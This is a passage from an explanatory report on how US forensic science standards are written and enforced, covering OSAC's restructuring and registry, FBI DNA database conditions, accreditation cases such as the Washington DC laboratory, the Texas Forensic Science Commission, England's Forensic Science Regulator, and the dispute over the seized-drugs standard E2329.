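NIST also closed the board's task groups on statistics and quality, whose members had reviewed standards across all the disciplines. Most of them were to stay on subcommittees or join the scientific area committees. Each area committee gained four voting seats for experts in statistics, quality, law and human factors.

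This change could strengthen or weaken the experts' influence. They used to advise and now they vote. The trace evidence committee has only two subcommittees, so if the other votes belong to its chair, vice-chair and subcommittee chairs, the four new members have half the votes. But only one of the four is a statistician. A group of statisticians could have pressed the same objection in every discipline, while a lone statistician has to persuade committee colleagues who may not share the concern. NIST set up an informal "community of practice" where statisticians can continue their discussions, but it has no role in approving standards.

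NIST cut the number of subcommittees from 22 to 19, ending those for fire and explosion investigation, speaker recognition and forensic odontology (dental evidence, including bite marks). SDOs can still publish standards in these fields and OSAC can still list them, but OSAC no longer has subcommittees dedicated to drafting them. NIST did not explain in its announcement why it chose these three. An eighth area committee, for emerging technologies, will try out new subjects before OSAC decides whether to make them permanent.

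Under OSAC's *Standards Review Rubric Scoring Model* (2026), reviewers now also agree on a score for each document on each of a fixed set of questions. A zero on any question normally sends the document back to its subcommittee, and an average of three or less also stops it. If the average falls between three and four, or any question gets a one, the committee or panel holds a ballot. Any other document that averages four or more passes automatically. Before October 2025, a standard needed the votes of two thirds of both its subcommittee and the board, so a document that scores well now faces fewer formal votes.

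The new system rejects some documents. *Forensic Science Standards Board Meeting* (2026), OSAC's agenda for August, lists five published standards that "Did Not Pass" and 21 that went onto the Registry in August and September. One of the five was an ASTM guide to sampling seized drugs, and the other four dealt with digital, audio or video evidence. The agenda gives no reasons for the rejections, so it isn't clear whether reviewers objected to the science or to something like a missing section.

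The reorganization has not obviously made OSAC faster. The Registry grew by only four standards between January and July 2026, while the panel was getting started. In July the panel was still working on a tape examination guide whose number dates from 2024. The changes also don't shorten the SDO's stage, which took most of the fiber guide's four years.

### A growing list

The Registry held 37 standards in 2020, shortly before the redesign, and 95 by the summer of 2022. It reached 211 in November 2024 and 245 in January 2026. NIST gave the latest count, 262, in September 2026.

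Some of this growth came from adding OSAC's own drafts, which made up almost a third of the list in 2024. Other additions replaced drafts already on the list. In September 2026, for example, OSAC added 14 standards, but the total rose by only nine because five replaced drafts. Not every entry is a test method. Of the 14 added that month, five dealt with training and one was a list of terms used in death investigation. Critics say many of the standards are too weak to matter, and even a strong one has no effect until a laboratory uses it.

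### Who has adopted the standards?

By September 2026, more than 290 forensic service providers had told NIST that they used standards from the Registry. A provider can be a crime laboratory, a police unit, a medical examiner's office or a private company.

It is hard to say what share of the field this is. The 2005 census of publicly funded crime laboratories is too narrow to compare with the 290. It counted 389 laboratories but left out the police identification units that did much of the country's fingerprint work, and Registry standards also cover forensic nurses and the handlers of detection dogs. NIST also counts each location of a laboratory system separately and accepts survey responses from providers in other countries. NIST's *OSAC Registry Implementation Open Enrollment* gives no total for the field, but when about 245 providers had reported, it called them "only a small fraction"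 of those to whom the standards apply.

Jones, who manages OSAC for NIST, writes in *Tracking Implementation of Standards on the OSAC Registry* that NIST relies on a survey because public sources don't readily show which standards a laboratory uses. NIST began accepting voluntary declarations in October 2019 and now asks providers to update their answers every summer.

A provider can be counted after adopting a single standard, even partially. The form NIST filed with the White House budget office lists the standards with boxes for "full", "partial", "not yet" and "will not implement". A representative fills it in, and the form requires no evidence, such as a copy of the laboratory's procedures or an auditor's report. NIST does not inspect the laboratory afterwards or penalize wrong answers. NIST publishes the results without names, so a defense lawyer could not use them to check what a particular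 laboratory had claimed.

The results depend heavily on who chooses to answer. In 2021, 138 of 155 respondents (89 percent) said they had adopted at least one standard. A year later the Registry was twice as long, but only 128 of 177 respondents (72 percent) said so. This is probably because a different mix of laboratories replied, not because so many had abandoned standards. Some answers in the running total may also be old. During the 2024 survey period, 46 providers reported for the first time and 89 updated earlier answers. Those 135 are far fewer than the 245 that NIST was counting a year later.

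Even a laboratory that honestly answers "full" is describing only its written procedures. Someone would have to look at case files to find out whether examiners follow them. The survey is still useful for learning which standards laboratories find easy or hard to adopt, and Jones reports that some laboratories have moved from partial to full adoption.

Stolorow, Desiderio and colleagues argue in *Standards in the OSAC Registry* that the rigor of a forensic test should not depend on where the police collected the evidence. This is a good argument for national standards, but it works only if laboratories nationwide adopt them. With a voluntary list, rigor still depends on the laboratory unless an accreditor, a court or a law requires the standard.

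### Who pays for OSAC?

The Justice Department originally funded OSAC. In 2017, the year the Commission closed, the Trump administration proposed cutting NIST's total budget from $962 million to $725 million. Under that budget, NIST planned to reduce its support for OSAC and end its centrally managed forensic research programme. NIST admitted that the cuts would "significantly slow progress" on the problems the National Research Council identified in 2009.

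Congress funded OSAC despite the administration's proposed cut to forensic science. A House subcommittee appeared to accept the cut, but Senate appropriators set aside $3 million for OSAC and another $1 million for technical merit evaluations that the Justice Department had previously funded. The American Statistical Association reported that the final spending law, in March 2018, adopted the Senate's language. The administration's next budget again proposed cutting NIST's forensic research.

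Congress has since kept OSAC's funding fairly steady. It provided $3.3 million for 2022 and $3.5 million for 2026, according to briefings by the Consortium of Forensic Science Organizations (CFSO), which lobbies for crime laboratories and medical examiners. CFSO's *Budget Brief* (2026) also lists $1.5 million for technical merit evaluations and $1.5 million in grants for SDOs in the 2026 budget.

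The grants come from the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, a law mainly about semiconductors. It directs NIST to support SDOs that make their forensic standards available to the public for free. The law gives part of the standards process a statutory basis, but OSAC itself depends on the 2013 agreement and annual funding from Congress.

### Why did OSAC outlive the Commission?

Low cost does not explain it, since OSAC costs about three times as much as the Commission did. Three other explanations are plausible, though some parts of them have better evidence than others.

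OSAC's founding documents place it in NIST, a technical agency that does not prosecute anyone. OSAC also differed legally from the Commission. NIST (2014) specified that OSAC would not advise the Attorney General and was not a federal advisory committee, so it had no two-year charter for Jeff Sessions to let lapse. Sessions probably would not have closed OSAC even if he could have, because his department went on supporting it. Being part of NIST did not protect OSAC's budget, since NIST itself had to propose the 2017 cut.

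OSAC's standards are also voluntary, which gives laboratories little reason to fight OSAC. A laboratory that dislikes a standard can tick "will not implement" and carry on. This may have kept OSAC alive, but that is an inference. The nearest thing to evidence is a comment by Jones that voluntary adoption signals a healthy profession to legislators. The comment suggests how NIST presents OSAC to Congress, but not why Congress pays for it.

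The laboratories' support is well documented. CFSO's *Flash Brief* (2022) says that CFSO had worked with Congress for several years to expand OSAC and create the grants for SDOs. CFSO's members include the associations of laboratory directors and fingerprint examiners, and the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, whose standards board is the kind of body the grants are meant to fund. The Commission had no comparable lobby, although the laboratory directors' society had supported it.

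It is less certain whether this lobbying saved OSAC. The CFSO's account dates from 2022 and doesn't describe what the group did in the 2017 budget fight. The American Statistical Association publicly opposed the cuts, so OSAC had support from outside the laboratories too. Senate appropriators may also have had their own reasons to save it.

OSAC's survival in 2017 is only limited evidence that it can withstand political pressure. The administration was cutting most of NIST's budget lines, and nothing in its proposal suggests that it was punishing OSAC for a particular standard. OSAC has kept its funding when a president wanted to save money, but it has never had to keep it after publishing a standard that seriously damaged prosecutors' cases. NIST also took away the board's approval power in 2025 without a new law, so a future director could change who approves standards again.

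## Which forensic standards can be enforced, and by what means?

Laboratories have to follow a standard on OSAC's Registry only if someone makes compliance a condition of something they need, such as access to a database or permission to operate. A few bodies can impose such conditions. The FBI gained that power over DNA laboratories in 1994, fifteen years before the National Research Council's report.

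### Access to the national DNA database

The FBI keeps a national index of DNA profiles, which laboratories use through the Combined DNA Index System (CODIS). When a laboratory uploads a profile from a crime scene, the system compares it with profiles from other crime scenes and from people convicted of or charged with crimes. Congress authorized the index in the DNA Identification Act of 1994 and set conditions for using it. The current version, in the U.S. Code's *Title 34—Crime Control and Law Enforcement* (2021), requires a laboratory to meet the FBI Director's quality standards, hold accreditation from a nonprofit professional body and undergo an outside audit at least every two years. Access is "subject to cancellation" if the laboratory doesn't meet these conditions. Police agencies that use automated "Rapid DNA" instruments follow separate FBI rules.

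These conditions give the federal government influence over laboratories it doesn't run. A city laboratory without access to CODIS can still test DNA for local detectives, but it can't search for a matching profile in the rest of the country. The laboratory in Washington, DC, lost its accreditation in 2021 and its access to CODIS as a result. The D.C. Department of Forensic Sciences' *J&PS Performance Oversight Questions (FY2025-26)* (2026), which contains its answers to the city council, lists no new database entries for fiscal years 2022 and 2023. After the laboratory regained access in late 2023, it made 1,079 entries in a year, many of them from a backlog, and annual matches rose from 59 to 505.

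The conditions have become stricter over time. The 1994 law required laboratories and analysts to take outside proficiency tests about twice a year. The DNA Advisory Board, which drafted the first standards, noted in its preface to the FBI's *Standards for Forensic DNA Testing Laboratories* that there needed to be some way to ensure compliance, and it assumed that this would be accreditation. In 2004 Congress replaced the testing condition with accreditation and outside audits, and gave laboratories two years to become accredited.

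The FBI Director appointed the temporary board from names proposed by the head of the National Academy of Sciences and by societies of crime laboratory officials. The U.S. Code required the board to include scientists from state, local and private forensic laboratories, geneticists with no connection to a forensic laboratory, and a representative of NIST. According to *Principles of Forensic DNA for Officers of the Court*, the chair was Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist and Nobel laureate.

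The board could only advise the FBI Director, who issued the standards. Until the Director issued them, the guidelines of the FBI's DNA working group legally counted as the Director's standards. Guidelines that practitioners had written for voluntary use therefore gained legal standing immediately, and the board had time to prepare replacements, the first of which took effect on October 1, 1998.

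Like the National Commission on Forensic Science, the board was temporary. It was set to expire five years after its first appointments unless the FBI Director extended it. But its standards stayed in force after it lapsed, because the statute gives the Director a permanent duty to issue and revise them. Nobody had a similar duty to act on the Commission's recommendations.

SWGDAM, the successor to the FBI's DNA working group, took over the job of proposing revisions. The latest revision, which SWGDAM worked on and the FBI approved, took effect on July 1, 2025, according to *2025 FBI Quality Assurance Standards* (2025), a notice from A2LA, one of the main accreditors. The statute reserved seats on the board for outside geneticists but none in SWGDAM, so laboratory scientists probably have more influence over the standards now than they did in 1998.

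The FBI, an organization of practitioners, therefore holds the strongest federal means of enforcing a forensic standard. It approves the DNA standards, controls the database and runs a DNA laboratory that must follow those standards. Despite this overlap, DNA laboratories in 2009 worked under much stricter rules than other forensic laboratories. DNA analysis already had a sound scientific basis, so strict rules did not threaten the method, and laboratories wanted the database enough to accept audits. Jay Rockefeller's failed 2012 bill would have used other national databases in the same way.

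### Accreditation and the Washington laboratory

Except for DNA testing, state or local law mostly decides whether a laboratory needs accreditation, and only three states required it in 2009. Some large police laboratories have only recently gained accreditation or broadened it. Until November 2025, the New Orleans police laboratory was accredited only for firearms and crime scene work, according to *New Orleans Crime Lab Earns Full Accreditation for First Time* in the trade magazine Forensic. The accreditation now also covers fingerprints, drug chemistry and tests for body fluids. Chicago's police laboratory became accredited in 2026, according to the same magazine's *Chicago PD's Lab Achieves Accreditation* (2026).

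An accreditor can suspend or withdraw a laboratory's accreditation, but the law determines how much this matters. Losing accreditation was a serious threat to Washington, D.C.'s laboratory because the law that created it also required it to be accredited. The city moved the laboratory out of the police department in October 2012. *D.C. Forensics Lab Fails to Achieve Independence* (Office of the D.C. Auditor, 2022) describes it as the first independent forensic agency created after the 2009 report.

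The laboratory's downfall began with a murder case, *United States v. McLeod*. Four of its examiners concluded that the same gun had fired casings found at two homicide scenes. Outside examiners hired by federal prosecutors, who handle most serious local crime in Washington, concluded that the casings came from different guns. Two of the laboratory's own examiners had reached the same conclusion in further tests, but its managers hid those results. The city's attorney general told the council that prosecutors learned of the tests only after a judge ordered the laboratory to hand over documents (Racine, 2021, *Statement of Karl A. Racine, Attorney General for the District of Columbia*).

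Racine's office and the federal prosecutors hired three experts to audit the firearms unit, including Todd Weller, who chaired OSAC's firearms subcommittee. The laboratory refused to let them in, but from the information they could get, they identified five more cases in which its conclusions appeared to be wrong. In March 2021 they recommended that the unit stop work.

Two weeks later the accreditor, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), suspended the whole laboratory's accreditation. In *Immediate Suspension of the Department of Forensic Sciences' ANAB Accreditation* (2021), Pamela Sale, ANAB's vice president for forensics, wrote that there was credible evidence the laboratory had "deliberately concealed information from the ANAB assessment team". The withdrawal of accreditation took effect on May 2. ANAB had a strong reason to be strict, because its international recognition depends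 on following ISO/IEC 17011, which requires accreditors to begin withdrawing accreditation when they have evidence of fraud or concealment.

The withdrawal stopped all of the laboratory's in-house forensic work, and the city had to pay other laboratories to do it. ANAB issued a new certificate in December 2023, and the fingerprint unit regained its accreditation in January 2025. In early 2026 the city still had no firearms unit. Its DNA unit had three fully trained reporting analysts for a caseload that needed 14.

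The case shows that losing accreditation can be a heavy penalty, but it is poor evidence that accreditors find misconduct. The laboratory's leaders had repeatedly cited their accreditation as proof that nothing was wrong. Racine said the accreditation process would not have uncovered this kind of misconduct because "it is not designed to". ANAB had assessed the laboratory and investigated a complaint in 2020, but it suspended the laboratory's accreditation only after receiving the prosecutors' audit.

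The city had also created a Science Advisory Board to oversee the laboratory. The Office of the D.C. Auditor found that the board's nine volunteers had no staff and no direct access to the laboratory's records. The law required the board to be told immediately of every allegation of negligence or misconduct, but regulations written by the laboratory's own lawyer let managers decide which complaints to pass on. Federal prosecutors had opposed creating such a board in 2011, saying the need for one in addition to an accreditor was "not apparent".

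The auditor also criticized the prosecutors for investigating the laboratory themselves instead of using its complaints procedure, because she thought their investigation undermined its independence. Racine had already answered this kind of criticism by telling the council that the laboratory had refused his office's invitation to take part in the audit. Both had a point, since the prosecutors exposed evidence that favored a defendant, but the laboratory was not very independent if only prosecutors could check its work effectively.

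The laboratory's new certificate, ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2023), covers both ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, and the FBI's DNA standards. A state that requires accreditation could enforce OSAC's more detailed standards for other disciplines by requiring certificates to cover those too.

### The Texas commission

In 2005, four years before the National Research Council's report, the Texas legislature created the Texas Forensic Science Commission to investigate serious negligence and misconduct in crime laboratories. It did so after several convictions based on questionable forensic evidence. Prison Legal News names the case of Cameron Todd Willingham as one of the reasons. Texas had executed Willingham in 2004 for setting a house fire that killed his three daughters.

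The commission took up the Willingham case and hired a fire scientist, Craig Beyler, who reported in August 2009 that the finding of arson had no scientific basis. A few days before the commission was due to question Beyler in public, Governor Rick Perry, who had declined to delay Willingham's execution, replaced its chairman and two other members, whose terms had expired. The new chairman, a prosecutor named John Bradley, cancelled the meeting.

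In January 2011 the commission voted to ask the state's attorney general, Greg Abbott, what it was allowed to investigate, and Bradley (2011) sent the request. The ACLU, whose Texas branch filed a brief in the matter, saw Bradley's questions about jurisdiction as a tactic to block the inquiry.

In his reply that July, *Investigative Authority of the Texas Forensic Science Commission*, Abbott (2011) concluded that the commission could investigate events before September 2005 but could not evaluate evidence that had been tested or offered in court before then. It could also investigate only laboratories that had state accreditation when they did the work. Willingham was tried in 1992, so under this reading the commission could not evaluate the evidence from his trial. The wording of the 2005 law supported that reading, since it applied to evidence "tested or offered into evidence on or after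 the effective date". The result was still odd, because the commission could investigate an old case without being able to examine its evidence.

By then the state senate had declined to confirm Bradley, and a medical examiner had taken over as chairman. That September, the Austin Chronicle's *Texas Forensics* (2011) reported that the commission, because of Abbott's opinion, would not rule on whether the state fire marshal's office had been negligent. It still planned more than a dozen recommendations on arson investigation. Perry's intervention and the dispute over jurisdiction had delayed the inquiry for two years, and the commission never ruled on the central question of negligence.

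The legislature then expanded the commission's powers in 2013 and 2015. The commission can now open an investigation without a complaint and report on unaccredited laboratories and methods, although in those cases it may not decide whether anyone was negligent. The 2015 law, *An Act relating to the Texas Forensic Science Commission*, also gave the commission control of accreditation, which had belonged to the state police, who run crime laboratories themselves. It required analysts in accredited laboratories to hold a license from January 2019.

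Texas can now enforce forensic standards against both laboratories and analysts. Its courts may not admit a forensic analysis from a laboratory that lacked the required accreditation when it did the work. The Texas Forensic Science Commission decides which accreditors to recognize, and it can inspect laboratories and audit their records. If an analyst commits misconduct, the commission can reprimand the analyst or suspend or revoke the analyst's license. An administrative judge hears disputed cases.

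The commission's work has led a laboratory to close. In 2016 the commission audited the Austin police department's DNA laboratory and criticized how analysts interpreted difficult samples. The department stopped DNA testing there that June.

Most of the commission's cases are smaller. Laboratories must report their own misconduct and negligence. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *Fourteenth Annual Report* (2025) lists 416 such reports among the 825 matters received by November 2025. In one, a state police laboratory reported that a drug analyst had altered a form in a case file, either to hide a mistake or to avoid extra work. In another, a county laboratory reported that a toxicologist had changed a certificate so that she could renew her license in a second discipline. Some laboratories might not have disclosed such incidents to outsiders without a duty to report them.

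The Texas rules have gaps. Licenses are voluntary for fingerprint and digital examiners, and the commission does not require laboratories to adopt OSAC's standards. Unlike NIST, it publishes the names of the laboratories that do, and it says Texas has more of them than any other state. The commission's encouragement may explain this, but Texas is also a large state with many laboratories.

In February 2016 the Texas commission recommended that courts stop admitting bite mark comparisons until research supported them. The Innocence Project had asked it to examine the method after the case of Steven Chaney, who spent 28 years in prison for a murder after dentists matched his teeth to a mark on the victim. The recommendation did not bind judges, who decide for themselves whether to admit expert evidence. Texas can therefore punish an analyst for breaking the rules of an accepted method more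 easily than it can stop the use of a bad method.

### England and Wales

The Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales also had only advisory powers at first. The British government created the post in 2007 within the Home Office, the ministry responsible for the police. The regulator published codes of practice and set deadlines for laboratories and police forces to become accredited, but could not penalize those that missed them. Many police forces missed the October 2017 deadline for digital forensics.

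Successive regulators asked for legal powers. Their case grew stronger in 2017, when the authorities revealed that staff at a private toxicology laboratory in Manchester might have manipulated test data, which put more than 10,000 results in doubt. Parliament passed the Forensic Science Regulator Act in April 2021, fourteen years after the post was created.

The Act requires the regulator to write a code, which the Home Secretary and both houses of Parliament must approve. The first code took effect on October 2, 2023. It applies to police forces as well as private companies, and, unlike the Texas licensing rules, it covers fingerprint comparison. Breaking the code is not a crime in itself, but a court may take a breach into account when it considers the evidence.

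If the regulator believes someone's work poses a substantial risk to an investigation or a trial, it can investigate and issue a compliance notice. The notice can ban that person or organization from doing the work until they fix the problem. They can appeal to a tribunal. If they ignore the notice, the regulator can ask a court for an injunction. The regulator has had these powers for only three years, too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them.

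### Why did Texas gain powers when the Commission lost its charter?

The Willingham case gave Texas legislators a strong reason to act, since the state might have executed a man for a fire that nobody set. But scandal can't be the whole explanation, because the federal Commission ended even after the FBI admitted in 2015 to widespread errors in hair testimony.

A more important difference is that the Texas commission was created by statute. Perry could replace its members, but he could not end it by letting a charter expire, as Jeff Sessions did with the federal Commission. The Texas commission therefore still existed when the legislature met in 2013 and 2015. The state senate also had a say in who led it, and used that power against Bradley. Congress had no similar chance to overrule Sessions.

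The two bodies also made different demands of prosecutors. The Texas commission mostly investigates laboratories and individual analysts, and prosecutors can support that work because they lose cases when laboratories are unreliable. The federal Commission's advice affected how the Justice Department presented its own cases. This difference probably helped the Texas commission, although its Willingham inquiry threatened officials who had defended the conviction, and they resisted it.

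Texas legislators also limited the commission's new powers. It may not rule on a defendant's guilt or innocence, and its reports are not admissible in court. Before 2013 the governor chose four of its nine members, and the lieutenant governor and attorney general chose the rest. The legislature then gave the governor all nine appointments, even though a governor's appointments had disrupted the Willingham inquiry. But the governor must choose some members from lists supplied by universities and by associations of prosecutors and defense lawyers. Five of the nine members were serving on expired terms in November 2025, so the governor could have replaced a majority at any time.

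This control has not obviously made the commission timid. When it issued the bite mark recommendation, the governor appointed every member, and that governor was Abbott, whose opinion had restricted the Willingham inquiry. The legislature continued to support the commission afterwards. In the 2025 fiscal year it had $554,000 in state money and about $162,000 in license fees, and its adopted budget for 2026 was just over $1 million. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the commission is politically durable. The 2009 report had already cast doubt on bite marks, so the recommendation probably did prosecutors little harm. A finding against a method they use every week, such as fingerprint comparison, would be a harder test.

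England's experience fits the view that legislation matters most, but it also shows that an advisory body can last. The regulator survived fourteen years without legal powers, under governments of both main parties. The post was permanent, so no minister had to decide every two years whether to keep it.

| Body | Legal basis | Membership | Sanction | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, for DNA standards | Federal law of 1994 | FBI Director decides; SWGDAM proposes revisions | Loss of access to the national DNA database | Active; latest standards date from July 2025 |
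| DNA Advisory Board | Same federal law | Forensic scientists, outside geneticists and NIST | None | Expired; its work passed to SWGDAM |
| ANAB | Private body; some laws require accreditation | Professional staff and assessors | Suspension or withdrawal of accreditation | Active |
| Texas Forensic Science Commission | State law of 2005, with wider powers since 2013 and 2015 | Nine members: five from universities, two forensic experts, a prosecutor and a defense lawyer | Reprimand, or loss of an analyst's license; control over accreditation | Active |
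| Forensic Science Regulator, England and Wales | Advisory post from 2007; Act of Parliament since 2021 | One regulator | Notice banning work, backed by a court injunction | Active; code in force since October 2023 |
| National Commission on Forensic Science | Two-year federal charter | About 30 scientists, practitioners, lawyers, judges and others | None | Closed in April 2017 |
| OSAC | 2013 agreement between federal agencies | Several hundred practitioners, researchers and other experts | None | Active; 262 standards on its Registry in September 2026 |

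The Justice Department's rules on testimony bind only its own examiners, but the FBI's DNA rules influence states directly. In 2025 the FBI decided to let laboratories search the national database with crime scene profiles from Rapid DNA instruments, under certain conditions. Both accreditors that Texas recognizes began to treat Rapid DNA as a separate discipline. In July 2025, when the FBI's new rules took effect, the Texas commission changed its own rules to match the accreditors' change.

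## Who writes forensic standards, and does practitioner control weaken them?

Practitioners propose the revisions to the FBI's DNA rules, which are among the strictest in American forensic science. Practitioners also write most of the standards on OSAC's Registry, some of which critics consider too weak to matter. So practitioner control doesn't by itself make a standard weak, but it may make a weak one more likely.

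### Who holds the seats

NIST's *OSAC Roles and Responsibilities* (2014) defined a practitioner as someone "actively doing or managing casework" and set targets for the membership of each drafting subcommittee. NIST's *OSAC Charter and Bylaws* (2025) keeps nearly the same targets. The Academy Standards Board, which publishes many of OSAC's drafts, sets upper limits instead. *A Handbook for the Forensic Standards Development Public Comment Process*, an Innocence Project guide by Browne, Cohn and Chu, describes those limits.

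| Group | OSAC subcommittees, 2014 | OSAC subcommittees, 2025 | Academy Standards Board committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal practitioners | 20% | 20% | Government users of standards: at most one third |
| State and local practitioners | 30% | 30% | Same category as federal |
| Civil and other practitioners | 20% | 20% | Non-government users: at most one third |
| Researchers, including statisticians | 20%, shared with accreditation specialists | Part of a 30% minimum for non-practitioners | Academics and researchers: at most one third |
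| Defense lawyers | No share; seats on an advisory committee | Part of the same 30% | At most one third, shared with the rest of the justice system |

These are targets and limits, so a particular committee's membership may differ. In 2014 OSAC also set aside 10 percent of subcommittee seats for companies and others developing forensic technology.

In 2014, an OSAC subcommittee could have up to 20 members. The target was for 14 of them to be practitioners, including ten from federal, state or local agencies. A subcommittee needed a two-thirds vote to send a standard forward, which meant 14 of 20 votes. If all 14 practitioners agreed, they could therefore pass a standard without anyone else's support.

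NIST nonetheless wrote in its 2014 plan that each subcommittee should be balanced so that "no single interest dominates". A 70 percent practitioner share meets that standard only if federal, local and other practitioners count as separate interests. On some questions they do, since a federal laboratory can afford instruments that a county laboratory can't, and the two may disagree about which ones to require. But all practitioners have reason to defend the central method of their discipline.

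OSAC's governing board is more mixed. In 2014 it had five chairs of area committees, six representatives of professional associations, five researchers or measurement scientists, and a NIST official who voted only to break ties. One of the associations was the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners, which wrote the loose definition of "sufficient agreement" between bullets. Under the 2025 charter the board can have 22 members, including seven from associations and up to six at large. The at-large members must include at least one expert in each of forensic research, human factors, law and statistics. The fourth person to chair the board held the seat of the crime laboratory directors' society, according to NIST.

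The associations also help choose the experts who check practitioners' work. Under NIST's *OSAC Membership Nominations and Appointment Procedure* (2025), a committee chair with a vacancy recommends candidates to a nominations group made up of the associations' representatives, a NIST member and a chair. The board votes on the group's nominees but may reject one only for not meeting the eligibility criteria. This procedure covers the statisticians and lawyers on the area committees and on the panel that approves OSAC's drafts.

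Statisticians have had a few seats from the beginning. The American Statistical Association's *Statisticians Well Represented on Forensic Science Reform Oversight Body* (2014) names one on the board and one on each of three area committees, which could have up to 15 members each, and reports that others joined subcommittees. Defense lawyers had less influence on the drafts. They shared a ten-seat Legal Resource Committee with judges, prosecutors and other experts, and the committee could only advise.

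### How a committee can be balanced and still be controlled

NIST has told the White House budget office that OSAC needs a balanced membership for the government to make a "credible response" to the National Research Council's 2009 criticisms (NIST). Standards developing organizations have a similar rule, which the American National Standards Institute calls "lack of dominance". They apply it by sorting members into interest categories and limiting the size of each.

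The Academy Standards Board has a committee of seven to 25 volunteers for each discipline. It sorts the members into six categories, and no category may make up more than a third of a committee. But forensic laboratories can fall into two of the categories, because the Board counts government and non-government users separately. A committee of 24 could therefore have eight government users and eight non-government users, whose 16 votes would be exactly the two thirds needed to publish a standard.

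The rules permit this outcome but don't require it. They also leave room for judgement about which category a member belongs in. A retired examiner who now teaches, for example, could reasonably sit as an academic. Members propose their own category, and the Board's seven directors, appointed by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, decide.

ASTM International's forensic committee sorts its more than 400 members into four categories, none of which may hold a majority. One category is users of the standards. Another, "general interest", includes academics and government staff but also testing laboratories and consultants, so people who do casework can again appear in two places. The voting rule gives dissenters more protection, because a standard needs 90 percent approval in the main committee and a small minority can therefore hold it up. The committee can override a negative vote if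 it finds the reasons unpersuasive, but a separate ASTM committee then checks that the forensic committee followed the procedures.

This kind of balance rule prevents one employer or industry from controlling a committee. It was not designed for a profession whose members work for many employers but share the same training and methods.

### The first standard on the Registry

The first standard on OSAC's Registry was ASTM E2329-14, which tells laboratories how to choose a combination of tests to identify a suspected illegal drug. The text came from the old working group on seized drugs, SWGDRUG, and ASTM first published it in 2004. OSAC's seized drugs subcommittee put it forward without changing its substance.

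The three bodies were closely connected. According to minutes from June 2015 (SWGDRUG, 2015), one person would be the technical contact for the drug standards and would be expected to keep the OSAC, ASTM and SWGDRUG documents consistent. This saved work and avoided contradictions, but it also meant that approval by all three did not amount to three independent reviews.

The dispute was about how the standard described error. According to the standard, a suitable set of tests "effectively results in no uncertainty in reported identifications", barring "unforeseen error". The tests also had to "preclude a false positive identification", meaning the laboratory would never report a drug that wasn't there. David Kaye, the legal scholar who had followed the Commission, was a member of OSAC's legal committee. In *The First OSAC-approved Standard for Forensic Science* (2016), he compared the "no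 uncertainty" sentence with the National Research Council's demand that results from every forensic method indicate their uncertainty.

The OSAC Legal Resource Committee had raised the problem before the board voted. Its *LRC Comments to ASTM E2329-14* prints members' objections alongside the subcommittee's replies. Jennifer Friedman wrote that "Errors are always unforeseen" and that the sentence gave no information about error rates. She also wanted the standard to require specific quality checks, which the draft only gave as examples. The standard left each laboratory to set its own criteria for recognizing a plant under the microscope, and Kaye asked what those criteria should be based on.

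The subcommittee marked most of these objections "Not persuasive". It repeatedly answered that the document set minimum requirements and that the details depended on the laboratory, its accreditor and local law. It accepted that the two passages about error needed clearer wording, but classed both changes as "Editorial" and put them off until ASTM next revised the standard.

OSAC's board approved the standard on January 11, 2016. Kaye reports in *NIST Distances Itself from the First OSAC-approved Forensic Science Standard* (2016) that two of OSAC's three advisory committees, on law and on human factors, had objected. The third, on quality, did not seem to comment on the substance of standards.

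In March, NIST publicly objected to a standard that OSAC, its own organization, had just approved. NIST said scientists should not describe any measurement as "without the risk of error or uncertainty" and asked ASTM to review the language. It did not dispute the results of drug tests done under the standard. OSAC's board also asked ASTM for a review, two months after approving the text. Kaye found this puzzling and wondered why the standard should stay on the Registry while ASTM rewrote it.

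The standard stayed on the Registry. In July, NIST and the board said in a joint statement that the disputed phrase "means different things to different readers" (NIST, 2016). This was milder than NIST's position in March, when it had treated the phrase as scientifically wrong.

### The revision

ASTM's 2017 edition replaced "no uncertainty" with "reliable and scientifically supported identifications". Laboratories were now to "minimize" both false positives and false negatives, whereas the old text had ruled out false positives. OSAC then asked for comments on listing the new edition.

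Sixteen statisticians and lawyers still opposed it. In *Public Comments on ASTM E2329-17*, Banks, Bobashev and colleagues (2018) acknowledged the improvement but pointed out that the new sentence referred readers to another ASTM standard, which still contained the "no uncertainty" claim. An expert witness could therefore follow the reference and repeat the old claim. They also objected to the instruction to minimize both kinds of error. A laboratory that demands stronger evidence before reporting cocaine will report it wrongly less often but miss it more often, so there may be no set of tests that minimizes both errors.

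Five NIST scientists, writing on their own behalf, raised the more basic objection that the standard allowed 271 combinations of 18 listed technologies without stating how well a laboratory had to perform with any combination. They added that several of the listed techniques were of little use for directly identifying fentanyl when it made up 1 percent or less of a sample, as it often did in newer street drugs.

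Three other commenters, including Lynn Garcia, the legal committee's liaison to the chemists, agreed that the wording needed more work but wanted OSAC to list the new edition at once. They argued that laboratories would get the improved text sooner and reported that the drugs subcommittee was already removing the old claim from related standards. OSAC adopted the new edition, according to NIST's *ANSI/ASTM E2329-14 Standard Practice for Identification of Seized Drugs*. ASTM International has since revised the standard again and retitled it *Standard Practice for Designing Analytical Schemes for the Identification of Chemical Substances* (2025), which better fits a document about choosing tests rather than performing them.

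OSAC's board also looked into what had gone wrong in 2016. NIST's *OSAC Update*, a letter signed by the board's chair and a NIST director, names "ineffective communication" as one root cause. That is hard to reconcile with the record, because the lawyers had put their objections in writing and the subcommittee had promised to change the sentence. The board had both documents when it voted, so it had enough information to wait for the revision.

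The remedies were more useful than the diagnosis. OSAC began to document dissenting opinions at every stage, revised the form for judging technical merit, and added representatives of the advisory committees to the board and the area committees. NIST declined to take on a "gate-keeper role", so the board could still approve a standard that NIST scientists objected to.

### "Vacuous" standards

The seized drugs dispute was mainly about one false claim, but a standard can also be weak because it requires almost nothing. *Vacuous standards*, a 2020 article by Morrison, Neumann and Geoghegan, criticizes standards of this kind. They usually contain few requirements, which are often vague. A laboratory can meet them with little effort, and meeting them is not enough to produce scientifically valid results.

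Their examples are the two bloodstain standards that OSAC drafted and the Academy Standards Board published in 2019. ANSI/ASB 030, on quality assurance, requires only that a laboratory have a series of written procedures, and leaves their content almost entirely to the laboratory. ANSI/ASB 072, on validation, lets each laboratory largely decide how to run the tests and which aspects of performance to measure.

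The three critics consider the second standard more dangerous, because a judge who hears that a laboratory validated its method under a national standard may assume that the method works. They propose eight requirements for a validation standard:

1. The laboratory validates a method before using it to produce evidence for court.
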